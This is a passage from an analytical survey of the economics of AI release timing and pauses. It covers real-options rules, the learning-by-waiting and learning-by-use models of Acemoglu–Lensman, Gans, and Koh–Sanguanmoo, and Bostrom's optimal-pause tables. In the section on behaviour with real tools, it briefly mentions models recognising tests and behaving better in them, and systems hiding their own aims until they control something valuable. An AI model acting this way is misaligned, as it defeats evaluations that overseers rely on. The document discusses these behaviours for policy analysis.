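The ordinary rule is to invest as soon as V exceeds I. Under Dixit and Pindyck's rule, V must reach β/(β − 1) times I, a multiple that is always greater than one. The following figures use an interest rate of 4%.

| Volatility per year | Factor at a 4% payout rate | Factor at an 8% payout rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 20% | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 40% | 3.7 | 2.3 |

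With 20% volatility and a 4% payout rate, a firm should not spend £100 million on a project until the project is worth £200 million. Higher volatility raises this threshold because a firm that waits can avoid the bad outcomes and still take the good ones. A higher payout rate lowers it because the firm loses more income for each year it waits.

Several of the rule's assumptions fit a release decision badly. An investor in this model can lose no more than the cost, I, and knows that cost in advance. But a dangerous AI system can do harm worth many times what its developer spent, mostly to other people, and nobody knows the amount beforehand. The rule also assumes that value changes in small steps, but knowledge about danger tends to come in jumps, when a test result arrives or something goes wrong.

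The model also assumes that the firm holds an exclusive right that never expires. An AI developer has rivals, and a system that leads the field in spring may be ordinary by autumn. A higher payout rate can account for part of this. At a payout rate of 50% and a volatility of 40%, the factor drops from 3.7 to about 1.2, which leaves little reason to wait. But this calculation counts only the developer's own gains and losses. If a rival would release a similar system anyway, a delay may hurt the developer a lot and society much less.

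Volatility is the hardest input to estimate. An oil company can estimate it from decades of oil prices, but no comparable series records the value of an AI model to society. Since raising volatility from 20% to 40% nearly doubles the factor, the result of applying the rule to a release would depend mostly on a guess about volatility. The formula is more useful for showing whether each input raises or lowers the factor.

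*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) applies real-options reasoning to firms that adopt AI. Tewari, who works for a venture capital firm, uses a two-period model to compare full deployment now, a limited pilot, and waiting. If the average forecast stays the same, greater uncertainty about future AI raises the value of piloting and waiting but does not change the value of immediate deployment. A pilot beats waiting when the skills it builds are worth more than it costs.

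Faster progress can also be a reason to delay. A firm that deploys now may be able to use only part of later improvements without rebuilding its systems. Suppose it can use 30% of them, and there is a 60% chance that adoption will be profitable later. If we ignore what the firm would learn by deploying, an improvement in the expected future technology raises the value of waiting by twice as much as it raises the value of deploying now. The paper models one firm's profits without competition or harm to outsiders, so it does not establish when a developer should release. It does show why the best option may be neither releasing nor waiting.

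### Does the prospect of learning always favour caution?

The argument so far suggests that the more society expects to learn, the more careful it should be today. Epstein's *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (1980) proves this for all-or-nothing steps by comparing two information sources under the same prior. One source is more informative than another if nobody, whatever their decision, would be worse off using it. Better information never lowers the value of waiting, and it leaves the value of an irreversible step unchanged because no later choice remains. So if waiting was best with the poorer source, it is still best with the better one. Publishing a model's weights fits this all-or-nothing case well.

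Many other decisions are about amounts, such as how much computing power to use in a training run or how many users to admit. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, cautions that some conclusions about option value change when the choice is among levels of development rather than yes or no.

Epstein works out when the prospect of better information should change today's choice. He asks how much one more unit of that choice adds to later value, and how that amount depends on what people will then believe. Better information spreads those beliefs out, since some news will make harm look more likely and some less likely, but it leaves their average unchanged. If the value of the extra unit curves upward as beliefs change, this spread raises its average, and people should choose more today. If the value curves downward, they should choose less. If it does neither,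 the direction depends on the details of the information.

In one of his examples, a planner decides how much farmland to turn into roads. A field left unpaved is valuable later if the news favours farms, and it can still be paved if the news favours roads. The value of keeping one more field therefore never falls below zero, and it curves upward. The more the planner expects to learn, the less land it should pave now. Epstein finds the same for a manufacturer that can order machines early at a low price or later at a higher one. The manufacturer orders fewer machines early when it expects better information.

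When people are deciding how much to save, the prospect of better information can lead them to save more or less. Spending is the irreversible step, because money spent today cannot be saved for tomorrow. Someone who expects to learn more about the return on savings has a reason to keep more money available, but will also invest more wisely and so has less need to save. Which effect is larger depends on relative risk aversion, which measures how quickly an extra pound loses its worth as a person becomes richer. At 1, an extra pound is worth half as much to someone with twice the wealth, and at 2 it is worth a quarter as much. Epstein finds that the prospect of better information increases saving if relative risk aversion is below 1, reduces it if above 1, and has no effect at exactly 1.

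#### Harm that builds up

Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, study a problem closer to regulation. They start from the precautionary principle in the Rio Declaration, which holds that lack of full scientific certainty should not be a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. In their two-period model, people consume a good that may turn out to be toxic. The damage depends on the total amount consumed, as with carbon dioxide or asbestos, and scientists learn more about the damage before people decide how much to consume in the second period.

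Gollier and colleagues compare risk aversion with prudence, which measures how much more a person saves when future income becomes riskier. The prospect of better science reduces consumption today only if prudence is at least twice risk aversion. If relative risk aversion is a constant γ, prudence is (1 + γ) divided by consumption and risk aversion is γ divided by consumption, so this condition holds only if γ is 1 or less. Epstein found the same dividing line for savings.

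They then add irreversibility by assuming that people cannot remove the toxic stock faster than it decays. If prudence is at least twice risk aversion, irreversibility strengthens the case for restraint, at least for the kinds of risk and preference they examine. In their numerical example, two messages about the damage are equally likely, and learning raises the chance that a message is right from 50% to as much as 70%.

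| Relative risk aversion | Effect of more learning on consumption today, without irreversibility | The same with irreversibility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | falls from 10 to 4 | falls from 10 to less than 2 |
| 1 | none | falls once messages are right more than about 55% of the time |
| 2 | rises | falls at some levels of learning, rises at others |

The last row contradicts the general rule. People with a relative risk aversion of 2 who expect science to progress may sensibly consume more of a possibly toxic good today, even though they cannot undo its accumulation. Real people may well be in that position. Gollier and colleagues report that estimates of relative risk aversion range from 0.1 to 100, and that explaining the high returns on shares would require a value of about 30. Gollier and Treich conclude in *Option Value and Precaution* that the precautionary principle has a weak economic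 basis when it rests on this reasoning.

The value chosen for relative risk aversion may have affected advice on climate policy. Gollier and colleagues note that many climate models set it at 1, the one value at which learning has no effect unless irreversibility matters. These models found that learning mattered little, and people used this finding to support modest cuts in carbon dioxide emissions over the following decade. Gollier and colleagues offer the assumption only as a possible explanation of the finding, but it shows how a technical choice can influence policy advice before anyone considers evidence about harm.

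Narain and colleagues defend the older rule. They argue that it can hold even where Gollier and colleagues' conditions fail, because those conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and that the real exceptions are special cases of little practical importance. Their objection is strongest for irreversible harm, where more learning still reduces consumption at some levels even though the condition fails (last row of the table). It is weaker where harm is reversible and risk aversion is above 1, because learning then increases consumption for the risks that Gollier and colleagues' theorem covers.

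Later work narrows the gap between them. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, published by the research institute Resources for the Future, also finds that the rule holds more widely than economists had recognised. The paper finds that it holds wherever more flexibility makes information more valuable, but fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods. In Epstein's savings model, this unwillingness is equivalent to high relative risk aversion. For example, a risk aversion of 2 corresponds to a willingness to substitute of one half.

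Precautions can also be irreversible. Gollier and colleagues cite Charles Kolstad's work on pollution control, where a society that invests heavily and then learns that the damage is small cannot get its money back. In such a model, the prospect of learning more can favour smaller precautions today. A long pause in AI development could have a similar effect if a developer's research team broke up and was hard to rebuild. Counting only the irreversible harms of going ahead would then overstate the value of waiting. Regulation raises the same issue, and Gibson and Tang of the Harvard Kennedy School suggest treating it as an investment that governments can delay, expand, revise or abandon.

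The base example avoids these complications because release is all-or-nothing and the developer maximises an expected payoff without extra aversion to risk. Deciding how much to scale up the next model is harder. More capability today may add to the harm society has to manage later, as with the toxic good, but it may also bring wealth or knowledge that makes the harm easier to manage. An argument for scaling up more slowly therefore needs some estimate of how the harm accumulates, as well as evidence that better information is coming.

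## Does knowledge of harm come from waiting or from use?

In the base example, waiting one period beat immediate release only if the developer learned something about the danger in the meantime. Whether a pause is worthwhile therefore depends on how developers learn about harm.

In learning by waiting, people find out about harm through time or laboratory work, without wider use of the system. In learning by use, they find out only by developing the system further or using it more widely. For example, a laboratory can test whether a model knows how to culture a virus, but finding out what happens to pupils who write all their essays with a chatbot takes several school years of use. Economists have modelled AI adoption with each kind of learning, and more recently with both.

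### If time alone brings knowledge

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each of many sectors can keep an old technology or switch to a new one, such as generative AI. The new technology improves faster, but with probability p it turns out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. In a disaster, each sector using the new technology suffers yearly damage of h times its output, and with probability η it cannot switch back. Damage is proportional to the technology's quality, because a more capable system does more harm when people misuse it.

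If a disaster is coming, it arrives at a rate of λ per year. Each quiet year therefore makes it less likely that one is coming at all, and p falls at the rate λp(1 − p). A sector should switch when its immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck. If the new technology suits all sectors equally well, the condition is:

$$Q_N - Q_O > p\lambda\eta\left[\frac{Q_O}{\rho-g_O}+\frac{(h-1)\,Q_N}{\rho-g_N}\right]$$

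Q_N and Q_O are the sector's output with the new and the old technology, g_N and g_O are their growth rates, and ρ is society's discount rate. The left side is the extra output from switching now. On the right, pλη is the chance per year that a disaster arrives and traps the sector. The bracket is the present value of the loss, which is the old output the sector can no longer return to plus the damage in excess of its new output.

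Sectors with low damage meet this condition first, and the others follow as p falls, so the best adoption path is gradual. Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a 20% initial chance of a disaster, which would take 20 years to arrive on average. Damage ranges from one to five times output, half of the sectors would get stuck, and the discount rate is 4%. The old and new technologies start at the same quality, but the old one grows at 2% a year and the new one at either 2.6% or 3.8%. These inputs give the following path.

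| Years without a disaster | Chance that one is coming | Sectors that should have switched, 2.6% growth | The same, 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 0% | under 1% |
| 20 | 8.4% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5.3% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3.3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2.0% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1.2% | 100% | 100% |

Both paths are convex for most of their length, so adoption starts slowly and then speeds up. It speeds up even though p falls more and more slowly after the first years, because expected damage is p multiplied by h. Each time p halves, society can tolerate roughly twice the damage, and many more sectors qualify. If sectors differ in how much they gain from the technology instead of how much damage they risk, learning favours a path that slows down over time.

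The last two columns show that faster growth leads to slower adoption, except in the early years, when the better technology pulls ahead sooner. A sector that gets stuck suffers damage every year, and that damage grows with the technology. Damage that starts at 1 per year has a present value of 71 if it grows at 2.6%, and 500 if it grows at 3.8%. Faster growth also puts more of the technology's benefits further in the future, so a few years' delay loses only a small part of them.

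The size of the effect of faster growth depends heavily on how close growth comes to the discount rate. At 3.2% growth, the same condition gives full adoption after about 42 years, slightly sooner than at 2.6%. The extra delay becomes large only as growth approaches 4%, where the present value of the damage grows without limit. The direction of the effect depends on the size of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman show that in sectors where the damage is smaller than the output from the new technology, adoption should be higher when growth is faster, though still gradual. If the damage is uncertain, any chance that it is large lengthens the best delay, even when the expected damage is small.

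The assumption that society can grow more confident in a technology nobody is using matters more for the timing of checks. In the 2.6% case, no sector should switch in the first 18 years, yet the chance of a disaster falls from 20% to about 9% over that time. Acemoglu and Lensman call the assumption a simplification, but argue that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. They leave learning from early adoption to future work.

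### If only use brings knowledge

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) makes the opposite assumption. In each of two periods, a planner acting for society chooses a level of AI adoption from 0 to 1. Full adoption brings a benefit b per period. If AI is harmful, which has probability p, full adoption also does damage d, which is greater than b. With partial adoption, the benefit and any damage are proportionally smaller.

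If AI is harmful, the chance that the harm comes to light by the end of the first period equals x, the share adopted in that period. The planner learns nothing with no adoption and learns the truth with full adoption. Adoption therefore works like a test with a detection rate of x and no false alarms. If no harm appears in the first period, p, the probability that AI is harmful, falls, and it falls further when x is larger.

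The example below uses a benefit b of 1, damage d of 10 and a discount factor δ of 0.9, so a payoff next period counts for 90% of the same payoff now. Without learning, adoption is worthwhile only if b exceeds p × d, so the chance of harm p must be below 10%.

#### Reversible adoption

Suppose first that the planner can withdraw AI completely once harm appears. With full adoption in the first period, the planner expects b − pd at once, and in the second period keeps AI only if it is safe. Full adoption is worthwhile if:

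$$b - pd + \delta(1-p)b > 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p < \frac{(1+\delta)b}{d+\delta b}$$

In the example, the cutoff is 1.9/10.9, or 17.4%. A planner who puts the chance of harm at 15% should therefore adopt AI despite an expected loss of 0.5 in the first period. Adoption gives the planner an 85% chance of finding that AI is safe and gaining 1 in the second period, and that chance is worth 0.765 today.

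A cautious trial would do worse when the chance of harm starts at 15%. If the planner allows less than 37% of full adoption and no harm appears, the chance of harm stays above 10%, so the planner would still abandon AI in the second period. The trial would lose money and could not change the decision. In the reversible case, the best choice is always full adoption or none.

#### Irreversible adoption

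Now suppose that the planner can hold adoption at its first-period level but cannot reduce it. If harm appears, the part already adopted goes on doing damage. If none appears, adoption rises to 1. For chances of harm low enough to make that rise worthwhile, the expected payoff is:

$$(x+\delta)(b-pd) + \delta\,p\,(d-b)\,x(1-x)$$

The first term is the payoff if nobody learns anything. The second is the value of learning, which is the product of the chance that AI is harmful, the chance x that the harm shows, the share 1 − x that the planner can still hold back, and the net damage avoided, discounted by one period. Wider adoption makes harm more likely to show but leaves a smaller share to hold back, so the value of learning is highest at half adoption and zero with no adoption or full adoption.

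Setting the derivative to zero gives the best first-period share:

$$x^* = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{b-pd}{2\delta p(d-b)}$$

This reaches 1 when p falls to b/(d + δ(d − b)), which is 1/18.1, or 5.5%. Partial adoption is best above that point, until even the best share has an expected payoff below zero. In the example this happens at 11.8%, where the best share is still 41%, so the advice jumps from substantial adoption to none. (The January 2024 draft prints a cutoff of 20.9% for the reversible case and 14.1% for the irreversible one, but neither follows from its own payoffs.)

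| Chance of harm | No learning | Learning by use, reversible | Learning by use, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 8% | 100% | 100% | 65% |
| 11% | 0% | 100% | 44% |
| 15% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The table gives the best share to adopt in the first period. Irreversibility has opposite effects on optimists and pessimists. At 8%, a planner who would have adopted AI with no prospect of learning now holds back a third of it. At 11%, a planner who would have rejected AI adopts nearly half, because that is the only way to find out whether the rest would be safe.

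Gans also adds laboratory learning to his model, which allows a direct comparison with learning from use. Suppose the chance of harm is 10%, adoption is irreversible, and the planner can choose among three first steps. In one case, a laboratory is certain to find any harm during the first period, whatever the level of adoption, while in the other, harm appears only through use.

| First period | Harm shows in the laboratory | Harm shows only in use |
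|---|---|---|
| No adoption | 0.81 | 0 |
| Half adoption | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| Full adoption | 0 | 0 |

With a good laboratory, a pause is the best choice and half adoption gives up half of its value, but a pause achieves nothing without one. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a short account of the paper for general readers, gives the practical rule that a pause is worthwhile if people will learn about the harms during it, and that otherwise only the very worried have a reason to stop.

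#### What the result depends on

Making adoption reversible raises the cutoff for full adoption from 5.5% to 17.4%, more than any other change in the example. In a commentary for a wider audience, Gans (2024) therefore recommends reforms that make AI easier to withdraw, along with small-scale experiments while it is still possible to limit the damage.

Investment in limiting harm, such as stronger cybersecurity or retraining for displaced workers, partly replaces learning by use. At an 8% chance of harm, the knowledge gained from a full reversible rollout is worth 0.9 × 0.08 × 9, or 0.65. If society could halve the damage from 10 to 5, the same knowledge would be worth only 0.29. Lower damage would make adoption more attractive overall, but there would be less reason to hurry it for the sake of learning.

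Gans's model favors early use partly because it assumes that damage is proportional to adoption, so a 10% rollout does a tenth of the harm. That is reasonable for job losses, but a single user who succeeds in making a weapon could do the full damage. At a 5% chance of harm, a 10% rollout brings a benefit of 0.1 in the first period, while the expected damage is 0.05 if it scales with use and 0.5 if it does not.

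He also assumes that the chance of revealing harm is proportional to the size of the rollout. Some harms may stay hidden until use is widespread. If the chance of a signal is instead the square of the share adopted, a 10% rollout reveals a harmful technology only 1% of the time. At a 10% chance of harm with irreversible adoption, the best first step then rises from half to two thirds of full adoption, because learning requires a larger rollout, and the value of that step falls from 0.20 to 0.12.

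Gans presents his model as an answer to calls for a pause, and it rebuts the claim that pausing is cautious whatever the harm. It is weaker as an argument for speed, because most of the harms he has in mind are familiar, such as automation, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity. He says little about harms so large that society could not risk learning from the first case.

### Learning from both at once

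People learn about the harms of real systems both by waiting and by using them. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models knowledge that grows as a firm scales a technology up and also as time passes at a fixed scale. In the model, scale can only increase. Some harms may become visible only after both use and time, so neither a long wait at small scale nor a quick rollout is enough to reveal them.

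New evidence can also change how people read old evidence. An odd failure in a small trial may look harmless until a larger system fails in the same way. Koh and Sanguanmoo therefore avoid the standard simplifying assumption that the two kinds of learning provide independent information.

Koh and Sanguanmoo model a firm that controls the scale and a regulator that sets the rules. The firm may know more than the regulator, and it is more willing to gamble than society because it suffers less of the harm or captures more of the gain. The regulator doesn't know how the firm learns or how much it likes risk, so Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the rule whose worst-case result is best for society.

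They find that an adaptive speed limit achieves this. The regulator works out the path it would follow if it ran the technology itself with only its own information, and at each date it caps the firm at that path. The firm can do as it likes below the cap, without tax or penalty, and the cap moves as the regulator learns more. The result extends the hard quotas on research derived in *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024).

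In Gans's example, a regulator who puts the chance of harm at 10% would cap adoption at 50% in the first period, then raise the cap to 100% if no harm appeared and otherwise leave it unchanged. At 15%, the cap would start at zero and, with learning only by use, would never rise. If the regulator can also learn by waiting, because a laboratory has a 50% chance of finding any harm during the first period, a clean result lowers the chance of harm from 15% to 8.1%, and the regulator can then lift the cap.

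The proof that no rule offers a better guarantee than the speed limit has two parts. First, if the firm knows nothing beyond what the regulator knows, no rule can do better than the regulator's own best path, so the value of that path is an upper bound on any guarantee. Second, the speed limit always delivers at least that value. A firm that stays below the limit gives up immediate gains to keep the option of stopping if bad news arrives. Since the firm wants to scale up at least as much as society does, society does at least as well when the firm holds back as it would if the firm scaled up at the limit.

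Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, among rules with this guarantee, the speed limit is the only one the regulator would still want to keep at every later point, provided the technology has a finite number of levels. Under other rules, the firm might slow down or speed up to influence what the regulator does next, or the regulator might no longer want to enforce the rule.

The guarantee protects against ignorance about the firm but not against the regulator's own mistakes. To calculate the cap, the regulator needs a starting probability of harm, the sizes of the benefit and the damage, and an account of how its own knowledge will grow. In the example, a regulator who starts from a 4% probability of harm sets no limit, while one who starts from 15% forbids the technology. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them, and how to monitor and enforce them.

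They add a reason for waiting that does not depend on learning. They argue that slower scaling gives people time to make a harmful technology safe, through safety research or new laws, and they assume that this is no easier at larger scale. A pause can then be worthwhile even if harm shows only in use. Suppose that in Gans's example a one-period pause has a 30% chance of making a harmful system safe. The chance of harm falls from 10% to 7%, and the pause is worth 0.9 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.27 instead of 0.

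Writing in mid-2026, Koh and Sanguanmoo make the more contestable claim that the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4 was, in hindsight, premature. Their reasons are that more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and that continued scaling had taught people a great deal. What people learned from scaling is evidence for learning by use. The absence of harm is weaker evidence than it seems, because a danger with a 10% probability fails to appear nine times out of ten, and a pause to investigate it can still be a good decision. It is also weak evidence if the harm takes a long time to surface.

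### Which AI harms show up where?

Gans suggests that laboratory learning works only if the process researchers study stays the same in real use. This is true of drugs, building materials and many other physical products, which regulators screen before sale. Laboratory learning often fails when people change their behaviour in response to a technology, because researchers can find the direct effects in a laboratory but not the changes in behaviour.

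#### Abilities that help attackers

Dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice produce a pathogen, are most similar to the drug case. Testers can ask a model virology questions or have it attack a copy of a computer network while the public has no access to it. This is learning by waiting, but the information comes from the testing, so a pause without testing is worth no more than the empty pause in the base example.

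Learning by use is a poor substitute for waiting, since one successful attacker could do most of the damage in the first period. Use can still add evidence, because laboratory tests cannot fully establish whether real attackers would turn a model's ability into harm. A developer that hosts the model can gather this evidence from attempted misuse at much lower risk than one that publishes the weights.

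#### Behaviour with real tools

Some faults may appear only when an AI system works with real email accounts, payment systems or company code. If models can recognise a test and behave better in it, laboratory tests reveal little about harm, and in Gans's terms the chance of finding the harm in the laboratory may be close to zero. Waiting longer then adds little knowledge unless researchers use the time to build tests that models cannot distinguish from real work.

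A developer can often make this kind of use small and reversible, for example by letting a few of its own staff run the system with narrow permissions and a record of every action. This is close to the reversible case in Gans's model, but with less at stake. However, a system that pursues aims of its own may have no reason to act on them until it controls something valuable, which is a version of the hidden harm described above. Ten weeks without incident under narrow permissions are therefore only weak evidence about what the system will do with broad ones.

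Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, study a case between pure waiting and full release. The regulator first either allows an immediate release or requires an experiment in a sandbox, meaning limited use under supervision, and then uses the findings to release or withdraw the system. According to Gans, an earlier version of the paper assumes that the developer can shrink this kind of trial almost to nothing and still get a signal. That assumption fails for faults that appear only at scale.

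#### Effects on society

Effects on jobs, schools and public debate are the clearest case of learning by use. Gans gives the example of generative AI in education, which may at first make assessment harder and so demotivate students, but may later give them new and more personal ways to learn. A laboratory study would detect only the first effect, which could lead a regulator to delay a system that does more good than harm. A short test can also miss harm, as when a social media algorithm looks harmless in testing but changes people's behaviour more broadly once it is widely used.

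These effects take time as well as use to appear, and they are hard to reverse. Acemoglu and Lensman mention that schools may be unable to give up language models even after it becomes clear that the models harm learning. In Gans's model, partial adoption is best when adoption is irreversible, people learn about harm through use, and the chance of harm is middling. In practice, this might mean introducing a tool in some schools and comparing them with others, which also separates the tool's effect from other changes over the same years.

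Similarly, a government can learn by waiting while its neighbours adopt AI, because it learns from their use. Gans points out that when learning benefits others in this way, there is usually too little of it. Each country has a reason to let another go first, and if they all wait, none of them learns anything from the delay.

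## How long should a pause last, and at what point in development?

Koh and Sanguanmoo point out that a pause can give people time to make a system safer. Economists and philosophers who study AI systems that could end human control or human life focus on this benefit. They assume that safety research steadily lowers the risk of a launch while other losses build up, and they calculate when further waiting stops being worth it.

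### When to stop waiting

Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) summarises a very simple model by Damon Binder (2021). Binder weighs the one-off risk of launching a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, against the danger that builds up from other sources while people wait. In his model, the best time to launch is when the proportional rate at which safety improves has fallen to the level of the hazard from those other sources.

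The calculation is short if we simplify it further and count only the chance of reaching a safe launch. Let m be the outside hazard per year, p₀ the risk of launching today, and k the yearly rate at which research lowers that risk. The chance of reaching a safe launch after t years is:

$$e^{-mt}\left(1-p_0e^{-kt}\right)$$

The first factor is the chance of getting as far as the launch, and the second is the chance that the launch goes well. A little more waiting shrinks the first factor at the rate m. It raises the second at the rate kp/(1 − p), where p is the launch risk at that moment. These rates are equal when the launch risk has fallen to:

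$$p^* = \frac{m}{k+m}$$

The launch risk falls from p₀ to p* in ln(p₀/p*)/k years. The table uses a launch risk of 50% today and an outside hazard of 2.5% a year. Because k is a continuous rate, a k of 30% a year lowers the risk by 26% in a year, and a k of 300% lowers it by 95%.

| Rate of safety progress, k | Launch once risk falls to | Best wait | Chance of reaching a safe launch |
|---|---|---|---|
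| 2% a year | 56% | none | 50% |
| 10% a year | 20% | 9.2 years | 64% |
| 30% a year | 7.7% | 6.2 years | 79% |
| 100% a year | 2.4% | 3.0 years | 90% |
| 300% a year | 0.8% | 1.4 years | 96% |

The best wait is longest when safety progress is fairly slow. At 2% a year, research removes less danger than the delay adds, so there is no reason to wait. At 300% a year, researchers remove nearly all the danger in the first year and a half. Bostrom finds the same pattern when he counts expected years of life instead. Starting from a launch risk of 50%, his best delay is zero if the risk falls by 1% a year, 9.4 years if it falls by 10%, and 1.7 years if it falls by 90%.

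A long pause therefore needs more to support it than a high starting risk. Someone who thinks a launch today would be very dangerous, and also thinks that safety research is getting nowhere, has no reason under this rule to prefer a pause of five years to an immediate launch. (With a high enough risk, the better choice may be never to launch, which the simplified rule leaves out because it gives no value to life without the system.)

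### A short pause once the system exists

Bostrom asks what would be best for people alive now. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing and disease and extend this to about 1,400 years. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, launching raises their life expectancy whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where x is the chance that the launch kills everyone. This is true for any x below 97%. Bostrom compares the choice to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease.

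Bostrom also considers how delay could make AI safer, much as a patient can postpone surgery until the surgeons improve. He divides the future into two phases. In the first, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he does not define precisely, does not yet exist, and safety researchers have to work with weaker systems. In the second, AGI exists but its developers have not yet deployed it widely. Researchers can then test the actual system under controlled conditions and use its abilities to speed up their own work. Bostrom expects rapid safety progress at the start of this second phase, then slower progress as researchers solve the easier problems.

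For the second phase, he assumes that the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for the first 3.6 months, 25% for the next year, 5% or 10% for the five years after that, and 2% from then on. He also assumes that life after a successful launch is twice as good as life now, that people discount the future by 3% a year, and that they are mildly averse to risk.

The table gives the best pause between the arrival of AGI and its wide deployment, from the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. "Ordinary progress" is the yearly fall in risk before AGI exists and during the five years after the burst. The column headings give the risk of launching today.

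| AGI arrives in | Ordinary progress | 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 5% | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 0 years | 10% | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 4.1 years | 6.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 5 years | 5% | 3.6 months | 9.4 months | 1.3 years | 2.2 years | 5.0 years |
| 5 years | 10% | 1.5 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 3.0 years | 4.5 years |
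| 10 years | 5% | 1.2 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 10 years | 10% | none | 3.6 months | 1.0 year | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 20 years | 5% | none | 3.6 months | 11.1 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 20 years | 10% | none | none | 3.6 months | 3.6 months | 3.6 months |

At a starting risk of 1%, the best pause is zero in all eight cases. In the rest of the table, the best pause is often 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, which are the points at which Bostrom's assumed rate of progress drops. Binder's rule explains this pattern, because with an outside hazard of 2.5%, each drop in the rate raises the risk at which it makes sense to launch.

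| Time since AGI arrived | Yearly fall in risk | Launch once risk is below |
|---|---|---|
| First 3.6 months | 70% | 2% |
| The next year | 25% | 8% |
| The next five years | 5% | 33% |
| After that | 2% | 55% |

Suppose a system has a 20% launch risk on the day AGI arrives. After 3.6 months the risk is 14%, still above the 8% limit, so the pause should continue. After 1.3 years the risk is about 10%. Progress then slows to 5% a year and the limit jumps to 33%, so the developer should launch. This rule gives the same pauses as the whole first row of Bostrom's table, except at a starting risk of 80%, where it gives 6.0 years instead of the table's 6.3.

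The pause lengths therefore depend heavily on the schedule Bostrom assumed. If the burst lasted a year instead of 3.6 months, the simple rule would lengthen the pause for a 5% starting risk from 3.6 months to nine months. Nobody has measured how quickly risk falls once researchers can work on a new, much more capable system, so the table is better evidence for a pattern than for any particular number of months.

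A late pause gains more than an early one. In Bostrom's model, launch risk falls by 30% in the first 3.6 months after AGI arrives, a reduction that would take about seven years at the ordinary rate of 5% a year. If the decision-maker can also speed up development before AGI, it is often best to do so. For example, if AGI would arrive in ten years, ordinary safety progress is 5% a year, and a launch today carries a 20% risk, the best plan is to reach AGI immediately and then pause for 1.3 years, which brings the launch forward by 8.7 years. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The plan assumes that the burst of safety progress after AGI would be just as large for researchers who had no time to prepare as for researchers who had ten years, which seems optimistic.

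Bostrom also lists ways a pause could do harm. One that comes too early may look pointless and make people less willing to pause later. Development may move to less careful companies or countries. If chips and algorithms keep improving in the meantime, progress may be dangerously fast when the pause ends. He thinks the least troublesome pause is one where the leading developer uses its own lead to take precautions, because such a pause ends when a competitor catches up. He estimates the current lead at a few months, which limits how long this kind of pause could last.

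### Tests during the pause

In Bostrom's testing model, the decision-maker no longer knows how risky the system is. The launch risk could be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, all equally likely, so the average is 50%. Each time safety work has lowered the risk by another 20%, the developer runs a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. A system with a risk of 20% therefore passes four times out of five.

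If we ignore the repairs made between tests, Bayes' rule gives the following probabilities.

| Launch risk | Before testing | After one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14% | 28% | 35% |
| 5% | 14% | 27% | 32% |
| 20% | 14% | 23% | 23% |
| 50% | 14% | 14% | 9% |
| 80% | 14% | 6% | 1% |
| 95% | 14% | 1% | under 1% |
| 99% | 14% | under 1% | under 1% |
| **Average risk** | **50%** | **20%** | **12%** |

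Passing one test lowers the average risk from 50% to about 20%, and passing a second lowers it to about 12%. Failing the first test would raise it to about 80%. Two passes almost rule out the worst systems but do little to distinguish a system with a 5% risk from one with a 20% risk. Bostrom likewise says his tests are better at identifying terrible systems than at ranking tolerable ones.

A developer that can test needs a policy rather than a launch date fixed in advance. A policy is a rule that gives the best choice for every date and every set of results so far. Bostrom finds this policy by working backwards from the last date, as in the house example, with the developer choosing whether to launch or wait about every 18 days. He then compares it with the best fixed pause for a developer that considers the same seven possibilities but runs no tests.

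| AGI arrives in | Ordinary progress | Fixed pause, no tests | Average pause with tests | Risk at launch, no tests | Risk at launch with tests | Gain in expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 5% | 3.90 years | 5.05 years | 22.9% | 20.6% | 3.58% |
| 0 years | 10% | 6.30 years | 4.23 years | 15.4% | 16.9% | 2.95% |
| 5 years | 5% | 1.30 years | 3.23 years | 20.2% | 17.3% | 1.31% |
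| 5 years | 10% | 1.50 years | 3.03 years | 15.1% | 11.5% | 1.71% |
| 10 years | 5% | 1.30 years | 2.05 years | 15.7% | 14.8% | 0.37% |
| 10 years | 10% | 1.30 years | 1.09 years | 9.1% | 9.1% | 0.45% |
| 20 years | 5% | 1.30 years | 0.93 years | 9.4% | 9.6% | 0.28% |
| 20 years | 10% | 0.30 years | 0.25 years | 4.2% | 4.2% | 0.06% |

Tests lengthen the average pause in four cases and shorten it in the other four. In the second row they even raise the average risk at launch, by 1.5 points, yet people are still better off, because the launch comes two years earlier on average. (Bostrom describes the seven levels as the risk when AGI arrives. The launch risks in the lower rows fit only if they are the risk today, before the earlier years of safety work have reduced it.)

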